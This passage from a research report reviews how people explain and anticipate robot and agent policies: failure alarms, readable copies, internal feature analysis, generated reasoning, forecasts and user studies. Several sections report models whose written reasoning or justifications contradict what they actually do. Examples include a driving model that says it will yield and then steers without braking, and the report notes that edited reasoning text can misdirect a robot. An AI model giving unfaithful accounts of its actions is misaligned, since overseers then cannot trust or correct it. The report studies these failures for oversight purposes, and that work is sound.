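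Asking people to predict success is also the wrong way to test a description of a failure. Someone who learns that the robot may pick up something other than the tea can't tell how likely this is, but knows to watch which bottle it reaches for. The study did not measure whether people caught mistakes sooner. In a smaller study with 14 people and a real robot arm, one participant wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a soup can landing on a ceramic floor. A success rate doesn't show how much harm a failure does, because it counts a dropped can and a can left on the table equally as failures.

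Engineers can also leave the prediction to a program that monitors the robot and alerts the supervisor. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each person worked without alerts, with alerts triggered by a fixed threshold, and with alerts from a learned policy. They also checked the objects the robot had detected. A supervisor doing both tasks is unlikely to compare every scene with ten remembered examples.

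For VLAs, such alarms can now be very accurate. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors a network's internal activity for departures from the pattern of successful attempts. On π0.5, the method separated failing from successful attempts with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The alarm goes off only after the activity has departed from that pattern for several frames in a row. That may be soon enough for an arm hovering above a table, but a driver whose car has pulled out in front of a lorry has much less time to react.

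## Can a simpler copy, the network's internals or generated text explain the policy?

An alarm can alert a supervisor, but it doesn't show what the robot is about to do or why. To find out, engineers can train a readable copy of the network, examine the network's internal activity, or have a model generate text and forecasts about the robot's behaviour. None of these methods requires the policy to be optimal for any reward, so engineers can also use them on robots trained by imitation.

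For each method, it matters whether the explanation causes the robot's action or only accompanies it. If it causes the action, changing the explanation changes what the robot does. An explanation that only accompanies the action can still predict it well, as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But a barometer also falls when someone carries it up a hill, whatever the weather, and an accompanying explanation may similarly fail in unfamiliar situations, where people most need it.

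### Training a readable copy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, where each answer leads to another question or to an action. Anyone can follow a small tree by hand. To copy a network, engineers run it, record the situations it meets and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to the records. This is behaviour cloning with the network as the demonstrator, so the copy's mistakes can compound. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is easy to use here because the expert is the network, which can label as many states as engineers like.

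In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama refined this into a method called VIPER. A small tree can't match a large network everywhere, so VIPER concentrates on the states where a mistake would cost the most. It weights each state *s* by

*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the expected return from following the network's policy. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the formula that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Their tree for the video game Pong played perfectly, and they proved that another tree never loses a toy version of the game. Such proofs were their main aim. The Pong tree had several hundred nodes, which a computer can check but a person could hardly learn.

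VIPER weights its training examples using Q-values, which require a stated reward. Engineers can instead use plain DAgger to copy an imitation policy into a decision tree, but training then gives equal weight to harmless and dangerous disagreements between the tree and the policy.

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. Fidelity depends on which states engineers count. Suppose the two-merge car, which goes ahead in merge A and falls in behind in merge B, meets A 99 times as often as B. A decision tree that always goes ahead has a fidelity of 99% but is wrong every time the car meets B. Adding one question that separates the two merges would raise the tree's fidelity to 100%, but an algorithm that favours small trees may leave that question out. Engineers can also let the tree control the robot and compare returns,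 but a tree can get the same return as the network while behaving differently.

If the network controls the robot, a decision tree that copies it gives a wrong explanation whenever the two disagree, most likely in rare situations with few records to learn from. The tree needs almost no computing power, so the robot could run both and signal when they disagree, so that a co-worker knows not to rely on the explanation. If the tree controls the robot, the explanation is exact, and the only question is whether the tree performs well enough. Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which here means letting the tree control the robot.

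While the network controls the robot, the tree serves only as an explanation, and the two may respond to different inputs. In the earlier example of causal confusion, a dashboard light came on whenever the driver braked. A tree fitted to those recordings could predict braking from the presence of a pedestrian ahead, even if the network brakes because of the light. The tree would have perfect fidelity on the recordings but would wrongly predict that the network will brake for a pedestrian when the light is off.

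Trees also need inputs that people can name, since a reader can't interpret a question about the brightness of one pixel. VIPER's Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. For a robot with cameras, someone must first turn the images into a list of objects and positions, and the network may respond to something the list leaves out. A tree whose only input was the bottle's position would predict the same grasp after someone moved the camera, although π0 usually fails then.

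### Policies that are readable from the start

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, used a short, readable program as the policy itself, so there was no black box to copy. Users type driving instructions such as "slow down before turns", and a language model turns them into a program whose variables represent things like the desired speed. The system then fits the program's numerical weights to imitate the users' demonstrations. The language model also describes the program in a paragraph of English, which users can read before they add more instructions or demonstrations.

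The researchers asked 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a car to drive in a racing game. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. From a normal start on the training track, the two kinds of policy drove about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. The InterPReT policies needed 44% less demonstration data. They were also more robust, driving faster by 8.1 on unfamiliar tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions and 11.0 when the researchers added noise to the controls.

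On the training track, users of InterPReT rated their cars significantly higher than the other group did (p = 0.039), although the cars were about equally fast from a normal start. On unfamiliar tracks, where the InterPReT cars were faster, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). Reading a description of the policy therefore did not let people predict where it would do well. The study compared whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of the description from that of the instructions or the program.

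The description also omits the weights that training sets. It covers only the program's structure and some constants, so a user can learn that steering depends on the car's position in the lane, but not how strongly.

Still, the words in this system are a cause of the behaviour. One description used a variable called "border" to mark sharp corners, and the user then wrote an instruction to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4, which became a line of the program. But the car has to receive its speed, its heading and the shape of the track as a list of numbers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot would need other models to extract these numbers from its cameras, and those models would be black boxes themselves.

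### Looking inside the network

Researchers who want to keep a large network can study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to estimate a familiar quantity, such as the gripper's height, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what the robot does.

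It is hard to know which activations to change, because a network typically represents many things with overlapping patterns of the same activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these patterns. It rewrites the activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. In one layer of OpenVLA, for instance, it turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 possible features, of which about 64 are active at once. Researchers who study language models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Naming features is harder for a VLA, because its outputs are motor commands instead of words.

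*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for features linked to events in the robot's movement. The researchers' program finds moments when the gripper's path bends and groups similar moments into events such as grasping or releasing. It then ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those events. To test a feature, the researchers set it to zero while the robot worked on simulated LIBERO tasks. The table shows the resulting change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over a few features of each kind. The action expert is the part of π0.5 that generates movements.

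| Part of the network | Success before the edit | Features that change at events | Features active throughout the task | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.4 | −8.1 |

Only the OpenVLA result suggests that the method found features specifically linked to events. In the vision-language part of π0.5, removing one feature hardly mattered. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail every time, which shows that the robot needed the feature but doesn't show what the feature did. The event features in OpenVLA were not specific to a task, because removing them did about as much harm on other tasks as on those the researchers had selected them for.

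The autoencoder can also lose information the policy depends on. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, its reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but replacing the real activations with the reconstruction cut the success rate from 68% to zero. Small errors shifted the predicted motor commands, and the robot typically stalled. Jin and colleagues therefore changed only the chosen feature's contribution to the activations.

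Gentler edits had effects that were easier to interpret. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature added 7.2 cm in a different task, with every attempt still successful. The ranking had not identified the first feature, which came from the random sample. When a physical arm was told to approach either red or yellow chips, suppressing certain features made it stop farther from the correct ones. The researchers kept these edits small because larger ones could cause violent movements, and they could not reliably steer the arm to a chosen colour.

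A co-worker could make little use of this. Jin and colleagues had another model write labels for the events, but the labels do not establish what each feature means. They also say that choosing a feature and a strength to produce a desired change is an open problem.

### Which words and images affect the action

Activation patching is a narrower test of whether particular activations affect the network's output. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. If they copy activations from a run with the instruction "pick up the banana" into a run with "pick up the apple" and the arm turns towards the banana, those activations encoded which fruit to pick up.

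*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this to π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, in more than 775,000 interventions. Early in the network, activations at the word for the object determine which object the robot selects. Later in the network, activations at other words carry its location. The action expert depends mostly on information from one to three adjacent layers. In MolmoBot, patching the information from one of 36 layers moved the planned path more than halfway towards the other object.

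A practical test gives engineers strong evidence that this finding is real. A version of MolmoBot whose action expert received information from only three of the layers succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, against 46.9% for the full model, and used a third less computing. Keeping only a single layer from outside the important band reduced success to 17.8%. For co-workers, the finding suggests that a robot could indicate which object it has selected before its arm moves, though the study did not include such a display.

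In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined how the wording of an instruction affects the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, more general terms or the names of objects that were not in the scene. They also reversed directions such as left and right, or deleted the whole instruction. They then patched activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how much the predicted movement changed relative to the recorded one.

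Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, but comparatively little to rephrasing. More surprisingly, they also reacted little to instructions that named an absent object, which in GR00T N1.7 had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The finding that the word for the object determines the robot's choice came from scenes in which both objects were present, which may explain the apparent conflict. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that the LIBERO tasks they used probably made the models look less sensitive to language than they are, because the scene leaves little doubt about what to do.

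The results for π0.5 also depend on the method. Exact patching requires a separate run for every measurement, so the researchers first used a quick estimate based on gradients. The estimate agreed closely with exact patching for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95), but the two were almost uncorrelated for π0.5 (r = 0.09). In several layers of π0.5, the estimate put the effect of reversed directions near zero, while exact patching found a strong effect.

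The study compared movements with recordings and never let the robot act, so it shows that words influence the action but not that the robot understands them. It does give co-workers some reason not to count on the robot to stop if they name the wrong object. The earlier test in which a robot closed its gripper where a missing bottle normally stood also supports this caution.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested which inputs matter at each stage of a task. They divided a successful run of OpenVLA-OFT into stages according to changes in its movements. They then reran the task many times, replacing some inputs in some stages, for example by swapping a camera's view for an average image. An input's score at each stage is the average gain in success from restoring it there, taken over many orders of restoring the inputs. In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed from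 one stage to the next.

This doesn't explain how the network works inside, but it may be easier to use. If the wrist camera matters most during the grasp, a co-worker can keep their sleeve out of its view then. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues' failure alarm uses internal features, but a supervisor can respond to it without knowing what those features mean.

### Reasoning that the robot writes before acting

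Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and the next step, then use those sentences as an additional input when generating movements. This is similar to chain-of-thought reasoning in language models. A co-worker can read the text and, if the system allows it, correct it. But the network still receives the images and the instruction directly, so its movements can have little to do with the text.

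In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the text. They used DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before every ten movement steps. Their program replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran the test on ten simulated tasks in a single scene where only language determines the goal.

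| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | altered | 76.5% |
| altered | written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| altered | correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, supplying correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and it helped on all ten tasks. The reasoning is therefore a cause of what this robot does. But the researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it remained 38 points below.

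The second row of the table is more worrying for anyone who relies on the text. In about three quarters of attempts, the robot completed the original task while its reasoning named the wrong objects throughout. The researchers had planted those names, so the figure does not measure how often the robot's own reasoning is wrong, but it does show that the robot can act against its written reasoning. The text's influence also varies between tasks and models. In three other groups of LIBERO tasks, altering the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the instruction and the reasoning described different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in its reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in its instruction.

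If a robot's actions depend on the text it generates, people can correct the robot by editing that text. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zawalski and others rewrote a robot's reasoning to reflect human feedback, raising its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Of all the explanations in this section, this one gives a co-worker the most scope to intervene, but anyone else who can edit the text can also misdirect the robot.

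Another test is to interrupt the reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes forcing a VLA to act after only some of its reasoning steps and measuring how much that action differs from the one it takes after all of them. A large difference suggests that the remaining steps matter. The difference was small even when the robot acted without any reasoning, which suggests that the text often changed the action little. This is probably because the robot's network started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. The measure is imperfect because reasoning that confirms an obvious choice would also leave the action unchanged.

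### When the text and the movement disagree

Interrupting or editing the text requires access to the robot's software, so a passenger can check only whether the text matches what the robot then does. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap", and proposes checking for it while the robot runs.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that the text and the action would always match if the text determined the action, but they could also match if the network chose the action in another way and the text merely justifies it. The study first examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA that write their reasoning. In 200 situations, an annotator compared the text from a version trained by imitation with the text from a version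 that had further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when the text had not changed, had become worse or did not fit the scene.

The researchers then trained a model called Pinocchio to detect inconsistencies between the camera images, the scene description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the planned path. They used its outputs as an extra reward for their own driving model. On about 20,000 situations from German roads, the path matched the written justification 43% of the time after imitation learning alone. Reinforcement learning on path accuracy raised this to 59%. Adding Pinocchio's reward raised it to 71%, but made the path error about 4% larger. The researchers used the same language model, Gemini, to label Pinocchio's training data and to evaluate the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases.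 In a separate check, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples.

Even the best of these versions planned a path that contradicted or ignored its justification in more than a quarter of situations. Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model reacted appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the latest Alpamayo. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to five scenes against three. Their model's path responded to the hazard in 32% of scenes and its text in only 18%, so when the text did not mention a hazard, a passenger could not conclude that the car had not reacted to it.

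In one scene with a cyclist, a version trained only for accurate paths generated text stating that it should slow down, but planned to speed up. Alpamayo generated text stating that it would yield, then steered without braking. A safety driver who believed either text would have a reason not to brake, as would a driver in merge A who knew only the training reward.

### Explanations written from recordings

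Most robots produce no text, but a language model can describe their behaviour from recordings. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fit a decision tree to the robot's recorded states and actions. To explain an action, they give a language model the path through the tree that leads to that action. The language model puts the path into ordinary language and answers follow-up questions. Having a specific path to explain reduces how much the language model invents. *From Actions to Words* uses a language model to summarise a whole policy instead of a single action.

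The robot's network has no part in writing these explanations, and editing them doesn't change what the robot does. Even a perfectly written explanation can be no more accurate than the tree or the recordings. A language model is also likely to supply the motives that people usually have. The two-merge car went ahead in merge A but fell in behind in merge B, where it had more room. Asked why it fell in behind, a language model might write that the gap was too tight. A reader who had not seen both merges would have no reason to doubt that explanation.

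### Why intentions must be recorded during training

People who ask why a robot did something often want to know what it was trying to bring about. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call this the intended outcome, meaning the future states that an agent trained by reinforcement learning expects after its action. They prove that, in general, no method can recover the intended outcome from an agent trained in the ordinary way.

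The lane change at the start of the report shows why. With *c* = 2, pulling ahead had a Q-value of −12, partly because of the time spent close to the other car. A manoeuvre that took 12 seconds and never came close to the other car would also have a Q-value of −12. Training keeps only the total, so two agents with different experiences can end up with identical Q-values and policies even when those values reflect different expected outcomes. No analysis of the finished Q-values can tell the two agents apart.

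Yau and colleagues solve this by having the agent record more during training. Alongside each Q-value, it keeps a running estimate of how often it expects to visit each later state, giving less weight to visits further in the future. It updates this estimate from the same experience as the Q-value. The researchers prove that multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and summing the results gives the Q-value, so the record is consistent with the values on which the agent acts. They tested the method on small problems, including blackjack and a simulated taxi. A robot with cameras has far too many states to store a separate estimate for each, so it would need to compress the record.

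Despite this result, engineers with a good simulator can still predict what a robot will do. They can copy the present situation into the simulator, run the policy forward and show a co-worker what happens. This gives the policy's actual consequences in the simulator, which may differ from the ones the agent learned to expect. People mostly need the actual consequences to anticipate the robot, but they may need the expected ones to understand why it made a mistake. A policy trained by imitation may have no expected outcome to recover, because its training rewards it only for matching actions.

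### Forecasts of progress, the next event and uncertainty

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built forecasts into a VLA from the start. They trained it on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failures. At each step it produces three signals along with its movements:

- progress, an estimate of how close the task is to completion, which should drop sharply when failure is likely;
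- the next event, a sequence of movements leading up to the next milestone, such as closing the gripper on an object;
- uncertainty, an estimate of how far its movement command might be off.

The progress signal resembles a return, because its training labels subtract 1 for every remaining step and a large penalty for failure. But the labels come from recorded outcomes, so they don't depend on anyone having acted optimally.

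Producing these signals did not lower the robot's success rate. On seven real tasks with 20 attempts each, LM-X succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7, though the two models had different training data. In a smaller simulated comparison, the success rate was 79.6% for a version that learned the signals from the beginning, 72.8% for one that added them after the main training, and 63.6% for one without them. These figures measure task success, so they don't show that learning the signals early makes the explanations more truthful.

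The signals were fairly accurate. Within a recorded attempt, estimated progress had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with true progress. The estimate could also fall, as it did when the robot abandoned an object without grasping it. A sudden rise in uncertainty gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, at a setting that also raised a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. For a robot that succeeds 73.5% of the time, that means about 7 false alarms and 27 failures in every 100 attempts. If the success rate rose to 99%, the same setting would produce about ten false alarms for every failure. The average warning time also doesn't show how many failures came without a warning.

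The next-event forecast comes closest of the three to what a co-worker wants, because it shows where the arm is heading. It extends up to 60 steps, or two seconds at the rate used in training. Engineers would have to draw it as a path on a screen or on the table. Lou and colleagues measured its error against the movements in held-back recordings, but a forecast that matches a recording well can still be wrong when the robot is about to do something the demonstrators didn't.

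They describe the signals as part of the control process, because the progress estimate feeds into the event forecast and both can feed into the movements. This is only partly true of the robots they tested. In four of the seven real tasks, the robot still made the event forecast, but they switched off its connection to the movements because the robot did better without it. The robot also did not use its own uncertainty to choose movements.

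Lou and colleagues accept that the signals are not necessarily causally faithful. The progress estimate might respond to something that usually accompanies progress, such as a visible hand. In one recording, it rose when a gripper came into view and fell when both grippers left the camera's view, although leaving the view does not undo any work. Covering the camera, moving an object or changing the instruction partway through a task would show what each signal responds to, but Lou and colleagues leave such tests to future work. They also did not test whether seeing the signals would lead a supervisor to step in sooner.

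## Do people predict the robot better after such explanations?

Even an accurate explanation can leave people unable to predict the robot, because they have to extend it to situations it doesn't cover. Some people may infer a goal for the robot and reason from that, while others may recall the most similar case. These two ways of predicting call for different kinds of explanation.

### How people generalise from examples

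People in the driving studies seem to have both inferred weights and remembered examples, since Huang's hybrid of the two models fitted their ratings better than either model alone. In the memory model, people who have never seen the car merge behind another car assign that manoeuvre zero probability. The hybrid gives each trajectory the smaller of the two models' values.

Even the best version of the hybrid, with a correlation of 0.61, accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the ratings. Huang built the memory model after noticing that people did badly on strategies they had not seen, then tested it on data from the same studies. Huang also sorted the situations and strategies into types by hand. The thesis mentions that people might instead choose a strategy first and then fill in the details, or infer an objective that changes with the situation.

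If people reason as in the hybrid model, showing them both halves of a contradiction may not help much. Suppose a passenger has watched the two-merge car go ahead in merge A and fall in behind in merge B, where it has more room, and has settled on the best-fitting weight, *b* = 1.98. The memory model treats all merges as alike, so it gives going ahead and falling in behind a probability of 50% each. With the inferred weight, the probability of going ahead in merge B is about 98%. The hybrid model takes the smaller probability for each option and rescales, so the passenger expects the car to go ahead in merge B with a probability of about 97%, despite having just seen it fall in behind there.

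Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked whether examples have to suit the learner's way of reasoning. They began with two programs as learners, one that inferred a reward and worked out the optimal actions, and one that copied the actions it had seen in similar states. For the first program they chose examples with SCOT, the algorithm that looks for the fewest demonstrations needed to determine a reward. For the second they chose the examples that most reduced its errors in other states. Each program usually did much better with the examples chosen for it.

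The researchers then tested 147 people on two of the tasks. In one, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. In the other, an agent read six blood measurements from a simulated HIV patient and decided which of two drugs to give, if any. They disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. Participants saw one set of examples and predicted nine further actions. The table shows how often the programs and the people were right about those actions.

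| Task | Examples chosen for | Copying program | Reward-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | inferring a reward | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | inferring a reward | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Guessing would give 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid, so people learned something from every set of examples, but not much.

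In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the examples meant for copying (p < 0.001). Their own accounts fit this result, since 78% described comparing a new patient with similar ones and only one person described working out what a treatment was for. But the copying set showed separate patients' readings, while the other set showed short sequences, which may have been harder to read.

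In the grid, the choice of examples made no difference. About 27% of people described looking for a goal and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who looked for a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who copied. But the grid agent was optimal for a reward based on tile colours, so there was a goal to find. The result does not show that looking for a goal would help people predict a policy that has no such reward. The researchers also did not assign people to a way of reasoning, so people who understood the task better may have been more likely to describe a goal.

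Most participants in Narayan's study who had to explain their answers also reasoned about costs and trade-offs. One wrote of "testing my theory of green's value". Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as doing inverse reinforcement learning. The classification is moderately reliable, as two coders agreed on 78% of the explanations they both read.

The robots in that study were optimal by construction, so reasoning about costs was bound to work. The instructions may also have encouraged it, since Narayan treats remarks about minimising energy loss as references to the instructions. Together with the HIV results, this suggests that people look for trade-offs when a task shows them the costs, and match cases when they can't tell what the numbers mean. These results provide little evidence about how people would cope with a robot whose trade-offs are inconsistent.

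### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested explanations of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- 1 point for every dot eaten;
- 1 point for every energy pill and every ghost eaten;
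- half a point for every time step survived;
- minus half a point for every time step alive, which teaches the agent to die quickly.

A hundred people then saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, making 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident" answers are those that people rated as confident or very confident.

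| Explanation | Correct | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affect the next action | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

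Only the video helped people identify all four goals clearly more often than guessing would. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that learned to die, which people identified 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign alone. With the forecast, people scored close to chance on the other three goals. With the map of the screen, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen a network uses for a given goal differ from the parts people expect to matter, so the map leads people to the wrong goal.

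People could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding of the next-action description almost as highly as that of the video, although it left them barely better than chance. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. With the next-action description, people who were very confident were right only 21% of the time. With the map, they were confident or very confident in almost half their answers and did no better than guessing. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also performed poorly while feeling confident. One was about which agent people preferred, and the other was about which rewards an agent prioritised.

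The experiment takes the training reward as each agent's true goal, but a trained agent may not be optimal for its training reward. With the video, 41 answers about the dot-eating agent were dots, the official answer, and 46 were energy pills and ghosts. Those 46 count as errors, but if the agent often went after energy pills, they might describe its behaviour better than the official answer does. Towers and colleagues saw their agents occasionally take actions that looked wrong for their goals, and they suggest longer training with stronger algorithms. That would make the test fairer, but it would also remove a difficulty that people face with real robots.

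Naming a goal is also a different skill from predicting an action. Someone who reads a description of the agent's next action knows what it will do, even if that action would suit all four goals. The low scores therefore show that people learned little about the agent's longer-term aims from these explanations, and often didn't realise it, but the explanations could still help people anticipate what the agent will do.

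### Studies that rely on ratings

The mismatch between ratings and accuracy is a problem for much of the evidence on explanations. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Some researchers who do involve users mostly ask for their opinions.

The simplest study, *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), showed 12 people two written explanations and asked whether each made sense. For each, 75% answered yes without reservation. This shows that most found the sentences readable, but an explanation can make sense and still be false, like the suggestion that the two-merge car fell in behind because the gap was too tight.

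The system in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws a diagram of an agent's play in a strategy game, with arrows showing how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another. Eight experienced players rated most aspects of the explanations above 4 out of 5, and the average trust ratings were all above 4. One player thought two arrows contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off.

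The players also predicted what would happen a few steps later. With the diagram, they were right 8 times out of 8. Without it, they could look back at earlier states and see scores for how much each feature mattered, and they were right 4 times out of 8. Prediction accuracy is a better measure than a rating, but 16 answers are very few. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. The researchers call the evidence exploratory.

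Accuracy can also be irrelevant if a study tests the wrong thing. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied networks into decision trees and showed one tree, for Ms. Pac-Man, to 50 people. In each of four trials, participants worked out which action the tree would choose, and at the end they rated their trust in it. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree, but not that they can predict the network or understand the tree's conditions, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The features come from another network and have no names. For LunarLander, a different game, one tree agreed with its network in 78% of states, so even someone who read that tree perfectly would have mispredicted the network in the other 22%.

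Another weakness of trust ratings is that a good explanation of a bad policy should lower them, as happened in the critical-state experiment when people saw the policy take a wrong action. If an explanation raised trust in every robot, people would rely more on the ones that fail.

A better design measures performance and opinion separately. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people practised a task, took a test and then rated their satisfaction. One group practised without explanations. The paper is about "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but tell people nothing useful. People could easily report being satisfied with such explanations, but comparing their test scores with those of the group that had none would show that the explanations hadn't helped.

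People's confidence sometimes matches their accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' study of counterfactual reasoning and demonstrations, people were less confident in the harder situations, where they made more mistakes. With the videos of Ms. Pac-Man agents, accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, but with the next-action description it fell from 29% to 21%. People seem able to judge their own answers when an explanation gives them useful information, but much less able to notice when it doesn't. An engineer testing an explanation doesn't yet know whether it works, so can't rely on people's confidence to find out.

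### Seeing goals out of habit

Videos, decision trees and summaries of critical states include no claim that a robot has an objective, but people may assume it has one anyway. A safety driver who watches the two-merge car go ahead in merge A could conclude that it is in a hurry, even if the engineers have avoided describing any objective.

People attribute goals to very simple things. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) cite a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which all but one participant described moving triangles and a circle as living beings. People treat robots similarly. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* compared how plausible people found various causes for the same behaviour in a human and in a humanoid robot. Their ratings did not differ significantly in 46 of 58 comparisons,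 though most of the exceptions concerned goals and dispositions.

In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched reinforcement-learning agents during training and described what they thought was happening. They also readily attributed goals, knowledge and decisions to the agents. The researchers warn that people may project goals that differ from the agent's own and mistake a policy update for deliberate strategy.

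In two of the prediction experiments, some participants seemed to attribute goals to the agent that it didn't have. Some people in Lage and colleagues' grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, people who read descriptions of the next action chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although those goals were correct only half the time. Towers and colleagues hypothesise that people preferred to believe the agents were playing sensibly. Participants had to choose one of four goals, so we can't tell from the study how many would have said the agent had none.

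According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions when they are uncertain and have no better explanation, and they show a similar bias when they suspect the behaviour is random. If so, the habit may be strongest with a policy that fits no simple objective, because such a policy is likely to puzzle people. For example, the passenger in the car that cannot see the other driver's wave might be especially keen to find a reason for the car's apparently random choices.

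But people do not always see intentions in things that move. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a standard set of animations in which pairs of triangles either bounce around at random or appear to act together. How often people use words for intentions depends on which kind they watch. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* cites several studies in which people were at first reluctant to treat machines as human-like and became more willing only after thinking harder about them. On that evidence, asking people to reflect on a robot might make them more likely to see a goal in its behaviour.

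People can attribute a goal to behaviour even when no ordinary goal fits. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied movements that are clearly intentional but achieve nothing outside themselves, as in dance. Adults concluded that the agent's goal was to make those movements. This resembles the copying reward, which rewards a robot for doing whatever its policy does. Such a goal explains little, but it need not mislead people. Someone who thinks the patrol robot's goal is to go back and forth between its posts will predict its movements correctly. The greater danger is a policy that appears to pursue an ordinary goal in the few situations people see but departs from that goal elsewhere.

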